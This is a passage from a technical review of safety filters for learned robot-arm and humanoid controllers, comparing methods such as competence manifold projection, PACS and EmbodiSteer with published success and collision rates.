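These maps all show that an acceptable configuration exists, but they don't show that the arm can get there from its current one. *Finding shorter paths for robot arms using their redundancy* (2017) gives an example from the UR5, whose elbow can turn a full circle in each direction. The arm hits itself whenever the elbow is near 180 degrees in either direction, whatever the other joints do, so the configuration space is divided into three separate parts. An elbow at 170 degrees cannot safely turn 20 degrees further to 190, but it can reach the same posture by turning 340 degrees the other way, to −170. The paper limits the elbow to the middle part, which loses no postures because angles repeat every 360 degrees.

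Sometimes the hand can reach every point on a path but cannot follow it. Suppose the two-link arm's shoulder can turn 90 degrees either way from straight ahead, its elbow can bend 150 degrees either way, and the hand must follow an arc half a meter from the shoulder. At that distance the elbow is bent by 90 degrees. If it bends to the left, the hand can cover directions from 53 degrees right of center to 127 degrees left. If it bends to the right, the range is the mirror image. The hand can therefore reach every point on an arc from 100 degrees left to 100 degrees right, but the elbow has to switch sides somewhere along it. Because the elbow cannot fold fully, the arm must straighten completely to make the switch, which takes the hand 20 centimeters off the arc.

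*A Classification of Configuration Spaces of Planar Robot Arms* (2013) notes that arms fail in this way very often. *IKLink* (2024) accounts for this by finding joint movements that follow a given hand path with as few such switches as possible. It assumes the task allows the arm to interrupt its movement, which it may not if the hand is holding a full cup.

### Commands the policy never mastered

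A learned controller can fail on a command that is reachable and has a safe path, because the policy never learned to carry it out. Cheng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *CMP*, study this problem on a four-legged robot with a six-joint arm on its back. The policy moves the legs and the arm together to make the hand follow a target trajectory. Each command uses 24 numbers to specify four future hand poses. A policy that can follow a trajectory forward may not be able to follow it in reverse, and a small change in one coordinate may require the whole robot to turn around. Including a command in the training data doesn't guarantee that the policy can carry it out, since the policy may have failed at it every time during training.

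*General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) points out that a deployed robot will inevitably receive aggressive, unfamiliar commands. Engineers therefore cannot remove them beforehand, but Cheng and colleagues' method, Competence Manifold Projection, replaces them with milder versions that the policy can probably handle.

A network called the encoder first compresses the command, given the robot's current state, into a latent vector z of six numbers. The policy then chooses joint targets from z and the state. For every state s and latent vector z, Cheng and colleagues define W(s, z) as the highest achievable probability that the robot stays safe forever if it acts on z now and receives the best possible commands afterward. This probability satisfies the recursion

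W(s, z) = 1_safe(s) × E[max_z′ W(s′, z′)],

where 1_safe(s) is 1 if the present state is safe and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the next states that might occur. It resembles the Hamilton–Jacobi value function, with a probability in place of a margin. If a command has a 90% chance of leading to a perfectly safe state and a 10% chance of leading to one that the robot can survive half the time, W is 0.95. The competence manifold is the set of latent vectors for which W is at least 1 − δ, where δ is the acceptable risk.

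### Training the estimator and shaping the latent space

Nobody can calculate W exactly, so a second network estimates it from simulated episodes. Its training target is 0 if the robot fails and 1 if the episode runs out of time. At every other step, the target is

0.2 × Ŵ(s′, 0) + 0.8 × (the target at the next step),

where Ŵ(s′, 0) is the network's own estimate for the next state and the latent vector at the origin, which training makes the safest or nearly so. Suppose this estimate is always 0.9 and the robot falls. The target is 0.18 one step before the fall, 0.32 two steps before and 0.44 three steps before, so the network learns to distrust the commands that led to the fall.

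Cheng and colleagues prove that targets of this form are on average no higher than the true W, because the commands in an episode can't be better than the best possible ones. The proof assumes that the values it builds on are correct, but in practice they come from the network. Counting a timeout as 1 raises the targets, because an episode lasts about 13 seconds and a robot that is starting to topple when it ends is counted as safe forever.

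The estimator would be enough to reject a bad command, but finding a better one would take a search. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by arranging the latent space so that safety falls with distance from the origin. During training, a penalty pulls each latent vector toward a bell-shaped distribution around the origin with width

R = 1 / (W + ε)³,

where ε is 1 minus the average W in the current batch of data, and upper and lower limits keep R from becoming extreme. A command of average safety has a width of 1, and one whose W is 0.2 below average has a width of about 1.95. In six dimensions, vectors from such a distribution have a typical length of about 2.4 times the width, so the first command ends up around 2.4 from the origin and the second around 4.8.

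Once the policy is running, the whole correction is one line:

z_safe = z × min(1, R_safe / ‖z‖).

With R_safe = 2, a vector of length 5 shrinks to 40% of its length, and a vector shorter than 2 stays the same. The direction does not change, so the robot attempts something similar but less extreme. When told to push far to one side, the robot made a small, safe turn instead. The correction doesn't use the estimator, and the controller took 2.99 milliseconds per command, compared with 2.97 without protection.

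### Surviving without reaching the target

Cheng and colleagues ran 7,000 simulated trajectories in each of three conditions: familiar targets, targets behind the robot, and targets corrupted by sensor noise that occasionally shifted them by tens of centimeters. The unprotected controller was UMI-on-Legs, an existing policy for the same kind of robot. One baseline, Latent Shielding, is based on Nakamura and colleagues' latent filter, and the other uses a learned barrier function.

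| Controller | Survival, familiar targets | Survival, targets behind robot | Survival, sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 85.3% | 4.7% | 6.9% |
| Latent Shielding | 90.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Learned barrier function | 95.9% | 7.1% | 19.8% |
| Projection, R_safe = 2 | 94.7% | 46.9% | 40.3% |
| Projection, R_safe = 1 | 84.2% | 82.5% | 56.7% |
| Projection, R_safe = 100 | 94.9% | 5.1% | 16.1% |

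At a radius of 100, the projection should almost never change a command, and most of the benefit on unfamiliar commands disappears. Most of that benefit therefore comes from the projection itself rather than from the different way of training the policy.

A robot can survive without reaching its target. With R_safe = 2, the hand was on average 79 centimeters from targets behind the robot and 4.5 centimeters from familiar ones. With R_safe = 1, more robots survived, but the average error rose to 102 centimeters for targets behind the robot and 15.6 centimeters for familiar ones. Under sensor noise, the error at R_safe = 2 was 11.8 centimeters.

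Clipping the command to a permitted range is simpler than the projection and worked better for targets behind the robot. With rules the team designed for the purpose, survival was 90.2%, compared with 46.9% for the projection. But when the team reversed familiar trajectories in time, survival was 33.0% with clipping and 65.2% with the projection. Adding rear targets to the training data had a similar drawback, because survival was 87.0% on those targets but 30.2% on reversed trajectories. Clipping is probably the better choice when engineers know which commands will cause trouble, while the projection is more useful for commands nobody anticipated.

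On the real robot, the team ran 15 tasks three times each with every controller.

| Controller | Familiar | Moderately unfamiliar | Extremely unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 80.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Latent Shielding | 73.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Learned barrier function | 80.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Projection | 100% | 93.3% | 86.7% |

Each percentage is the survival rate in only 15 trials, but the gap between 0 and 14 survivals on moderately unfamiliar commands is too large to be chance. On the extreme commands, the hand missed by an average of 19 centimeters and 50 degrees.

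The projection also interrupted a feedback loop. The robot estimates its own position from a camera, and the estimate drifts when the robot moves rapidly. The drift shifts the target relative to the robot, and without the projection, the controller reacts violently. The resulting shaking makes the estimate worse until the robot crashes. The projection weakens the reaction by shrinking the latent vector.

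### Why the bound is statistical

The projection failed in three of its 45 hardware trials. In one, the estimate was too optimistic and the robot began to oscillate. In the other two, the command was still unsafe after the projection shortened it.

Such failures are possible because the penalty only encourages the encoder to place risky commands far from the origin. The six-dimensional distribution is also broad. Its vectors have a typical length of 2.4, but lengths between 1.7 and 3 are common, so safe and risky commands overlap. When Cheng and colleagues compared pairs of points, the one farther from the origin had the lower estimated safety in 94% of cases.

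The acceptable risk δ also does not translate into a survival rate for a whole task. W assumes the best possible commands from the next step onward, but the operator may send another risky one. If every command carried a 0.1% risk, the chance of surviving 500 of them would be about 61%. The team therefore chose R_safe by testing different values. They state that their guarantees are statistical and that the method complements external safety monitors rather than replacing them.

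For arm folding, the larger gap is the definition of failure. An episode counted as a failure only if the robot's body or arm touched the ground. Exceeding a joint limit lowered the reward but did not count as a failure, and neither did self-collision. According to the paper, self-collision could be added to the definition without changing the method. Adding it would require retraining the policy, and the tests did not include it.

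### Adjusting targets to the surroundings

Competence Manifold Projection doesn't account for obstacles, so it would pass on a familiar command even if a shelf were in the way. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (Gadde, Mailk and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem with RECAL, a network that adjusts the targets for an existing humanoid controller. The controller can balance, walk and move its arms but has no information about its surroundings.

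RECAL receives a point cloud from depth cameras and the positions of 37 points on the robot and anything it is holding, such as its elbows and the corners of a box. An attention mechanism relates each of the 37 points to nearby obstacles. RECAL then changes the walking speed, the turning rate or the arm targets and passes them to the unchanged controller. It learned these corrections by imitating two teachers that had exact obstacle positions in simulation. One teacher used rules similar to a barrier function, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning.

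The main tests gave the robot targets that were easy to follow in open space but led to collisions among obstacles. In the hardest version, the shares of episodes without a collision were as follows.

| Task | Controller alone | With RECAL | With teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, arms free to adjust | 32% | 91% | 96% |
| Walking, arms frozen | 33% | 86% | 89% |
| Carrying an object | 51% | 92% | 100% |
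| Reaching into shelves | 45% | 81% | 87% |
| Reaching while holding an object | 39% | 72% | 81% |

RECAL improved safety without sacrificing reaching accuracy, unlike the projection on targets behind the robot. Gadde and colleagues measured the distance between hand and target only while the robot was clear of obstacles. In the hardest version, RECAL cut the average distance by about half when the robot's hands were empty and by 28% when it was holding an object. This was partly because some targets were outside the controller's effective range, and the reaching teacher had learned to compensate.

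Reaching with an object was the hardest task even for the teacher, so better imitation alone would not solve it. Gadde and colleagues also demonstrated all five tasks on a real Digit humanoid, but they give no success rates for it. The robot touched its surroundings lightly in a few cases.

RECAL assumes that obstacles stay still, and its cameras miss some obstacles above and behind the robot. The collision figures include contact with the surroundings but not contact between the robot's own parts. Preventing self-collision still requires a constraint on the final joint commands, as in Morton and colleagues' tests.

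RECAL also gives no signal when no collision-free motion exists. An operator who keeps giving an impossible command would see the robot hesitate or miss without learning why. A reachability map could show when the target is beyond the arm's reach, but not when only an obstacle makes the motion impossible.

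## How policies respond to corrected actions

A filter that changes a policy's output also changes what the policy observes next. If the correction takes the arm somewhere the demonstrations never went, the policy's next action will probably be worse, and the filter may have to correct that one too. Errors then compound as they do in ordinary imitation learning, except that the filter causes the first one. Beaudin and colleagues suspected that this loop was why π0 completed none of its two-armed tasks when X-Safe filtered its actions.

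Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, describe the loop with two distributions: p₀(s), how often each state s appears in the demonstrations, and p_S(s), how often the robot visits that state when the policy and filter run together. Training makes the policy competent on p₀, but the robot needs competence on p_S. Nobody can match p_S exactly in advance, because it depends on the policy, the filter and the surroundings.

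### Deadlock, livelock and lost progress

Suppose a policy has learned to move the hand to a cup in a straight line, at 2 centimeters per step. It learned from demonstrations that stayed within 3 centimeters of that line, and from them it also learned to correct half of any sideways error at each step. Somebody then puts a box in the way, with the face that the hand meets at 45 degrees to the line. The filter projects each command onto this face, so the hand can slide along the box but not enter it.

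At the first step, the policy commands 2 centimeters forward, and the filter changes this to 1 centimeter forward and 1 sideways. At the second, the policy also commands half a centimeter back toward the line, so the hand slides less far. If y is the distance from the line in centimeters, each step moves the hand sideways by

1 − y/4.

The distance grows from 0 to 1, 1.75, 2.31, 2.73 and 3.05 centimeters. After five steps, the hand has left the region the demonstrations covered. The calculation optimistically assumes that the policy still behaves sensibly there.

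If the box extends 5 centimeters to that side, the hand never gets around it. The hand slows to a stop about 4 centimeters from the line, in a deadlock, because the policy's command there points straight into the face and the projection removes all of it. A fallback that backed the hand away would only turn the deadlock into a livelock, like the one on Beaudin and colleagues' xArm, because the policy would keep bringing the hand back to the same place.

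If the box ends at 3.5 centimeters, the hand gets past it after eight steps but is then 3.6 centimeters off the line. The policy may close the gripper beside the cup and continue with the gripper empty. The arm has then lost its progress on the task, but the filter does not intervene because an empty gripper is safe.

### Failures under guidance

*EmbodiSteer* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures on robot arms. Its diffusion policy outputs hand poses and learned from demonstrations with a gripper that had no arm attached. EmbodiSteer fits the policy's output to a particular arm during generation. At each of 16 denoising steps, the software converts a provisional joint trajectory into hand poses, which the unchanged policy refines. The software then uses the Jacobian to convert the refinement back into joint movements. Finally, a small quadratic program moves the joints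 away from obstacles while disturbing the hand's motion as little as possible.

The paper's failure analysis illustrates three problems but doesn't measure how often each occurs. A large correction can take the robot into states where the policy's observations are out of distribution, and the policy then fails to recover. The arm can still collide, because the quadratic program treats curved constraints as flat and the software caps each correction. A small correction during grasping or placing can make the gripper miss or drop the object.

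The main results give some idea of how common the failures without contact are. Wang and colleagues tested three tasks on nine simulated arms.

| Task | Success, no obstacles | Success, obstacles but no guidance | Success, obstacles and guidance | Collisions with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing toast | 94.4% | 43.4% | 74.8% | 4.6% |
| Turning on a faucet | 87.9% | 41.6% | 60.6% | 27.1% |
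| Making coffee | 89.7% | 22.2% | 57.2% | 2.8% |

In the coffee task, at least 40% of the guided episodes failed without a collision, whereas about 10% failed when there were no obstacles. The corrections may not explain all of the difference, because the obstacles could also appear in the wrist camera's images. But in the faucet task, the success rate rose and then fell as the guidance got stronger. The obstacles stayed the same, so the corrections must have caused the fall.

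Guidance was still much better than no guidance. On two real arms, it raised the number of successful trials from 25 of 60 to 47 and cut the number with a collision from 58 to 4. Without obstacles, the policy had succeeded in 49 trials.

### Keeping the path and changing its timing

If leaving the demonstrated path causes the trouble, one remedy is never to leave it. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, propose path-consistent safety filtering, or PACS, which slows or stops the arm along the path the policy has planned. If q(s) is the arm's configuration at position s along the path, the joint velocities are

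q̇ = q′(s) ṡ,

and the filter changes only ṡ, the speed of travel along the path. Suppose the elbow turns twice as fast as the shoulder. PACS slows both in proportion, so the arm passes through the same postures later. A filter that braked only the elbow would take the arm through postures the policy had not planned.

PACS works as follows.

1. The policy outputs an action chunk of joint movements. The software adds them to the current joint angles to get a list of waypoints.
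2. It computes the fastest trajectory through the waypoints that respects the limits on joint speed, acceleration and jerk. This takes about 5 milliseconds.
3. Up to 1,000 times per second, the filter takes the next short piece of this trajectory and adds a braking maneuver along the same path.
4. It computes the space the arm could occupy during this movement, using swept volumes, and the space any nearby person or object could occupy. The second calculation allows for sensor delay, measurement error and the object's maximum speed and acceleration.
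5. If the movement satisfies the safety rule, the arm carries out the next piece. Otherwise, it carries out the last braking maneuver that passed the check.

PACS therefore keeps the same kind of guarantee as Holmes and colleagues' planner, as long as the assumed limits on tracking error, measurement error and human movement hold.

The stricter of two possible safety rules requires the arm to be still before anyone could touch it. The other permits contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below a threshold for pain or injury. Römer and colleagues used thresholds of 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for an eye. An arm that strikes with an effective mass of 3 kilograms reaches these energies at about 42, 10 and 2.6 centimeters per second.

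The policies receive no explicit speed readings, to keep a slowdown from giving them inputs outside their training distribution. In the simulated tests, a policy could still have inferred its speed from the last two hand poses, but slowing down barely affected its success rate.

The team tested PACS on a real Franka arm in three tasks that brought the arm close to a person. The arm had to sort blocks while a person took some away, take blocks from a moving hand, and bring a fork to a mouth. The feeding trials in the table used a printed face with a hole for the mouth. Each row covers 30 trials per condition.

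| Task and policy | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Unsafe time steps without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

PACS eliminated the violations with almost no effect on success. Without it, every trial included at least one.

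The paper's abstract also reports that PACS beats reactive filters, which steer the arm aside, "by up to 68 %" in task success, meaning percentage points. In three simulated tasks with a ball moving over the table, the policy succeeded in 72% of trials with PACS and 4% with a control barrier function. This comparison slightly favors PACS, because that version permitted gentle contact while the barrier function had to prevent all contact. Under that stricter rule, PACS achieved 69%, a lead of 65 points. In the real sorting task, the lead was 37 points (80% against 43%).

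The barrier was also an unusually weak baseline. With it, the policy succeeded in only 11% of trials on the easiest simulated task, compared with at least 92% without a filter. Correcting a policy's actions doesn't always hurt its performance, though. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a barrier correction applied after the policy had generated its action raised success among fixed obstacles from 35.7% to 57.0%.

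PACS has a more basic limitation with fixed obstacles, such as a box or the robot's own base, which don't eventually move out of the way as a person's hand does. In the worked example, PACS would stop the robot's hand in front of the box and leave it there. Römer and colleagues designed the method for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to future work. If the safety check included self-collision and posture limits, PACS could stop an arm from folding, but it could not open the arm again. A diffusion policy might eventually sample a different path from the same observation, but this is not guaranteed.

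### Demonstrating the detours

When the direct path stays blocked, the arm has to leave it, so the policy has to work away from that path too. Huang and colleagues therefore varied the demonstrations. They began with 50 ordinary demonstrations per task and added 150 more of one of three kinds: ordinary demonstrations, curved and sideways-shifted paths without a blocking obstacle, or detours above and to either side of an obstacle.

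Two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, were trained on each dataset and tested on a real Franka arm with an obstacle on the direct path. The safety filter used a barrier function to keep the gripper away from the obstacle. The table gives task success in 20 trials per condition.

| Added demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge into basket | π0.5, closing a drawer | GR00T, sponge into basket | GR00T, closing a drawer |
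|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths | Yes | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Detours | Yes | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The robot collided in every trial without the filter and in none with it. With ordinary demonstrations, adding the filter almost eliminated π0.5's successes. Unfamiliar states may not explain all of this loss, because an unfiltered robot can hit the obstacle and still finish the task. The last three rows are a fairer comparison, since they all use the filter and differ only in the training data. Varied paths helped almost as much as detours in most cases, even though the varied-path demonstrations contained no blocking obstacle.

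Huang and colleagues also give a short proof of when added demonstrations bring the training data closer to p_S. They measure the distance between two distributions by

TV(q, r) = ∫ |q(s) − r(s)| ds,

which ranges from 0 to 2. If a fraction β of the data comes from a new distribution p_ν, the distance from the whole dataset to p_S is at most

(1 − β) TV(p₀, p_S) + β TV(p_ν, p_S).

If the ordinary demonstrations are at a distance of 1.6 from p_S, the new ones are at 1.0, and three quarters of the data are new, the combined distance is at most 1.15. The difficult part is establishing that the new demonstrations are closer to p_S. The proof assumes this, and the paper infers it from the success rates instead of measuring it.

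The remedy requires relatively little data. With only 50 added demonstrations, π0.5 still succeeded safely in 60% of the sponge trials after training on detours and 50% after training on varied paths. The benefit of detours may also transfer between tasks. When the team combined detour demonstrations for the sponge with ordinary ones for the drawer, the safe success rate on the drawer was 65%, compared with 5% for ordinary demonstrations alone. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that guided policies in their coffee task succeeded more often when they had learned from more demonstrations, or from the same number of more varied ones.

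The demonstrations don't guarantee that a policy will avoid obstacles. When the team switched off the filter, π0.5 avoided the familiar obstacles in 80% of trials after training on varied paths and 65% after training on detours. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%. Any guarantee must come from the filter, which in this case protected only the gripper. To prepare a policy for corrections that keep an arm from folding, demonstrators would also need to vary the elbow's posture, for example by repeating the same hand movement with the elbow swung to different sides.

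### Penalizing unsafe motion during training

A policy that outputs fewer unsafe actions needs fewer corrections. Wei, Wu and Haghbayan (2026), in *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?*, added a penalty for insufficient clearance to the usual imitation loss:

loss = imitation error + λ × average of max(0, δ − d)².

Here d is the distance between part of the arm and the obstacle, δ is the desired margin, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average covers only cases where d is less than δ. With a margin of 10 centimeters, a link that passes 4 centimeters from the obstacle contributes 0.06² = 0.0036, while one that passes at 12 centimeters contributes nothing. Training requires the obstacle's position, but the finished policy uses only camera images and the written instruction.

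The team fine-tuned RDT-1B, a VLA model with 1.2 billion parameters, to reach for an object near an obstacle in simulation. They then moved the obstacle to a substantially different place. A trial counted as a safe success if the hand finished within 10 centimeters of the target and the arm stayed more than 2 centimeters from the obstacle.

| Demonstrations | Penalty | Safe success | Closer than 2 cm, or collision |
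|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | 8.25% | 46.0% |
| 40 | δ = 10 cm, λ = 1 | 29.0% | 30.25% |
| 40 | δ = 15 cm, λ = 4 | 18.25% | 12.75% |
| 120 | None | 19.0% | 31.0% |
| 120 | δ = 10 cm, λ = 1 | 23.0% | 27.0% |

The penalty helped most when there were few demonstrations. Making it much stronger kept the arm farther from the obstacle but reduced safe success, probably because the penalty conflicts with the demonstrations. They came within 6.6 centimeters of the obstacle on average, so a margin of 10 or 15 centimeters penalizes the policy for copying many of them accurately.

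Even with the strongest penalty, the arm came too close to the obstacle in about one trial in eight, so this method makes violations rarer but doesn't rule them out. Engineers could penalize small gaps between the arm's own links, or a short distance from hand to shoulder, in the same way, but Wei and colleagues tested only obstacle clearance.

A clean test record does not guarantee safety. In *Learning the Right Abstraction*, Zhang and Negrut (2026) trained an arm policy inside a fast neural model of the arm's dynamics. When tested in a detailed simulator, the arm reached 97 of 100 goals with no contacts or joint-limit violations. A hundred clean trials are still compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3%.

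### Correcting an action while the policy generates it

Guided sampling leaves the policy's training alone and corrects an action before it is complete. EmbodiSteer does this with obstacles, and Bodmer, Zurbrügg and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Policies in Physics*, do it with an inverse-kinematics cost. In the kind of diffusion model they use, each denoising step combines the model's prediction μ with random noise ω:

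x_{k−1} = μ(x_k) + σ_k ω.

Their method replaces ω with a chosen correction δ_k. An optimizer looks for the smallest corrections that bring the final hand pose within reach, by minimizing

½ Σ ‖δ_k‖² + Σ β_k J(x_k),

where J is the distance to the nearest pose the arm can reach and β_k sets how much that distance matters at step k. The strict version also requires J to be below a small tolerance at the end. Because the corrections take the place of noise that the model would have added anyway, the result tends to stay close to what the model learned.

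The team tested this on 1,200 simulated grasps with a five-fingered hand. The hand succeeded in 75.0% of grasps when it floated freely without an arm. The team also tested the hand on an arm called the Dynaarm.

| Correction | Reachable grasps | Successful grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Move the finished grasp to the nearest reachable one | 54.6% before the move | 27.0% |
| Project onto reachable poses at every step | 99.9% | 23.7% |
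| Follow the gradient of the reachability cost | 99.3% | 58.8% |
| Optimize the noise, strict version | 96.4% | 69.8% |

Projection made almost every grasp reachable but had the lowest success rate. The nearest reachable pose often does not hold the object. Safety filters that project actions have the same weakness, because the nearest safe action may not be useful for the task.

The strict version took 5.5 seconds per grasp, compared with 0.08 seconds for ordinary sampling, which is too slow for continuous control. A faster version for policies that use camera images took about 0.3 seconds. In simulated pick-and-place tasks, the faster version raised success from 44% to 67% on a Franka arm and from 26% to 42% on the Dynaarm. It made little difference to success at opening drawers.

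None of these versions guarantees a feasible action. The strict solver can fail to find a solution, and 3.6% of its grasps on the Dynaarm were out of reach. The faster version only penalizes infeasible motion. EmbodiSteer offers no guarantee either, and it measures the arm's distance to obstacles but not the distances between the arm's own links.

Both methods could still reduce how much a final safety filter has to correct. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, guidance during sampling had a 64.2% success rate, with collisions in 11.5% of episodes. A single barrier correction after sampling had a 57.0% success rate, with collisions in 17.9% of episodes. Correcting the action earlier therefore helped, but most of the improvement over the uncorrected policy came from using a good correction, regardless of when it was applied.

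### Does a policy come to depend on its filter?

In reinforcement learning, engineers can run the filter during training, so that the policy experiences the states that corrections lead to. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tested this using a filter based on a control barrier function, on a simulated point-shaped robot that had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. Some versions also reduced the reward whenever the filter intervened, with larger reductions for larger corrections. The table gives success rates in 1,000 test environments.

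| Used in training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter depended on it. Without the filter, it performed worse than a policy that had never had one.

Suppose, for example, that an elbow is near its limit and the filter lets it close at no more than 50 degrees per second. The filter reduces commands of 60 and 100 to 50, so both lead to the same movement and earn the same reward. Training therefore does not favor the lower command, and the policy's excessive commands do no harm until somebody removes the filter.

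Engineers can treat the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy, but neither choice alone trains the policy to lower a command that exceeds the permitted speed of 50. If the filter belongs to the environment, the learning algorithm attributes the result to the command of 100, but a command of 60 would have produced the same result. If it belongs to the policy, the algorithm attributes the result to the executed speed of 50, which small changes to the command of 100 would not alter. Yang and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment and add a penalty. The penalty distinguishes the two commands because 100 exceeds the permitted speed by 50 and 60 exceeds it by only 10.

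With the penalty in place, training with the filter barely changed the policy's success rate when it was run without the filter (92.7%, compared with 91.9% for training without it). The difference was larger when random disturbances affected the robot's motion (91.7% compared with 87.6%). The filter more clearly helped by preventing violations during training and making the policy learn faster.

Yang and colleagues then ran policies without a filter on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which avoided obstacles and climbed stairs 30 centimeters high. They argue that noisy state estimates make a run-time filter hard to use on such a robot. That argument is weaker for an arm bolted to a table, because its joint sensors measure its posture directly. Removing the filter also removes its guarantee. In the point-robot test, removing it raised the failure rate of the policy trained with both filter and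 penalty from 1.0% to 7.3%.

A policy's dependence on its safety filter matters even if the filter is meant to stay on. A sensor fault or an outdated model of the gripper can disable the filter or make it inaccurate, and a dependent policy is then especially likely to output unsafe commands. Some policies depend on the filter by design. For example, the outputs of Kiemel and Kröger's policies can be converted to accelerations only by using the range of safe accelerations. In other cases, engineers can test for dependence before deployment by switching the filter off in simulation and comparing the policy with one trained without a filter.

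## Failures that kinematic constraints do not catch

A perfect kinematic filter would keep an arm within its joint limits and prevent it from hitting itself or any modeled obstacle. The arm could still pick up the wrong cup, drop or crush the right one, or stop halfway to the table. Kinematic constraints can prevent only failures that show in the arm's geometry.

| Failure | Can a kinematic constraint prevent it? | Reason |
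|---|---|---|
| Joint-limit violation | Yes | It depends only on the joint's angle, speed and braking |
| Self-collision | Yes | It depends on the joint angles and the arm's shape |
| Collision with a known object | Yes | It also depends on the object's position, which the filter has |
| Grasping the wrong object | No | The right and wrong grasps can use similar postures |
| Dropping or spilling | Mostly not | It depends on the grip and on what the hand is holding |
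| Excessive force in a permitted posture | No | The joint angles look normal |
| Freezing | No | Standing still satisfies every constraint |

Kinematic constraints can prevent some spills. Petersen and Tedrake's limit on the gripper's tilt keeps a mug level, but it can't stop the mug from slipping out of a loose grip.

Excessive force is hard to prevent by limiting an arm's posture because a position controller acts somewhat like a spring, pushing harder the farther the hand is from its commanded position. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per meter, a command to move the hand 5 centimeters below a tabletop makes it press on the table with 50 newtons. The measured posture is the same as that of a hand resting on the table. A filter that has the table's height could reject the command, but some tasks, such as wiping the table, require contact. The filter also wouldn't catch a hand pulling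 too hard on a jammed drawer, because the hand doesn't enter any forbidden space. Limits on motor torque or a force sensor in the wrist address the problem more directly.

### How common each kind of failure is

Two benchmarks on real robots suggest that kinematic constraints can't prevent most failures. *ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on a single-arm and a two-arm robot in 2,700 runs. Over 90% of the failures were motor failures (the right object but a failed movement), reference failures (the wrong object) or timeouts. The rest were safety aborts, in which a person stopped the robot because it was behaving unsafely, and "constraint failures," which are violations of instructions such as "pick up exactly two blocks" rather than of kinematic limits.

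Based on the published success rates, about 2,060 runs failed. Safety aborts and constraint failures therefore account for fewer than about 206 runs, or less than 8% of the total. Wu and colleagues give no finer breakdown.

This probably understates how often geometry caused failures, because an arm stuck at a joint limit would count as a motor failure or a timeout. The benchmark also wasn't designed to start the arm in unfamiliar postures. When Weihing and Eivazi started it that way in simulation, 17.8% of episodes ended in self-collision. The share of failures that a constraint could prevent therefore depends heavily on the test.

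Yu and Qiu (2026) used different categories in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*. They ran four policies on the SO-101, a cheap tabletop arm, and 181 of 320 runs failed. Adding their counts for all four policies gives the following totals.

| Failure mode | Failed runs affected |
|---|---|
| Unstable grasp | 171 (94%) |
| Repeating movements without progress | 171 (94%) |
| Continuing as if an earlier step had worked | 130 (72%) |
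| Imprecise alignment | 17 (9%) |

The paper assigns each failed run a single primary failure mode, but the counts add up to 489, so the categories must overlap. No category covers joint limits or self-collision, so any such failures are counted under other categories.

The policies recovered from errors in only 19 of 127 opportunities. A kinematic filter would not have helped when an arm moved toward a box as if carrying a snack it wasn't holding. The filter could even have added to the repeated movements by causing a livelock, in which the arm keeps moving without making progress, and which looks much the same to an observer.

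### When the safeguard's inputs are wrong

Even the failures that a constraint can prevent may occur if the filter has the wrong information. Different faults affect different checks.

| Fault | Joint-limit check | Self-collision check | Obstacle check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced camera | Still works | Still works | Obstacles in the wrong place |
| Unseen obstacle | Still works | Still works | No protection from it |
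| Carried object missing from the model | Stopping distance may be too short | Misses the object | Misses the object |
| Faulty joint sensor | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

A knock that turns a camera by 2 degrees shifts the apparent position of an obstacle 1 meter away by about 3.5 centimeters. A filter with a 2-centimeter margin could then allow a collision. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, simulated a larger bump by raising a camera 10 centimeters mid-task. They studied the effect on policies, but a filter that used this camera without correcting for the move would place every obstacle 10 centimeters too low. X-Safe's test used a virtual obstacle, so it could not reveal such errors.

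An obstacle that no camera can see is absent from the model. The cautious remedy is to treat all unobserved space as occupied, but the arm often blocks the camera's view, so this could leave the arm little room to move.

A carried object changes the arm's shape and dynamics. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) describe a humanoid in their laboratory that encountered a load its policy had not been trained on. The robot moved fast and nearly hit itself.

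A faulty joint sensor is the worst failure for a filter meant to keep the arm from folding too far. If the elbow's sensor reads 5 degrees too low, a filter with a limit of 160 degrees lets the elbow bend to 165. At the shoulder, the same error misplaces the hand of a stretched 0.7-meter arm by about 6 centimeters. The fallback, a planned stop, uses the same readings, so it is wrong too. A mechanical stop or a second sensor on the joint doesn't share the fault. Software could also compare the gripper's position in a camera image with the position that forward kinematics predicts.

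In all these cases, the filter may approve a dangerous action and give no warning. Detecting the problem requires a separate monitor that checks whether the robot's observations or behavior have become abnormal.

### Why novelty alone is a poor alarm

A monitor that raises an alarm whenever the observation is out of distribution can miss failures in familiar scenes. It also raises false alarms, because a policy can often handle an unfamiliar scene.

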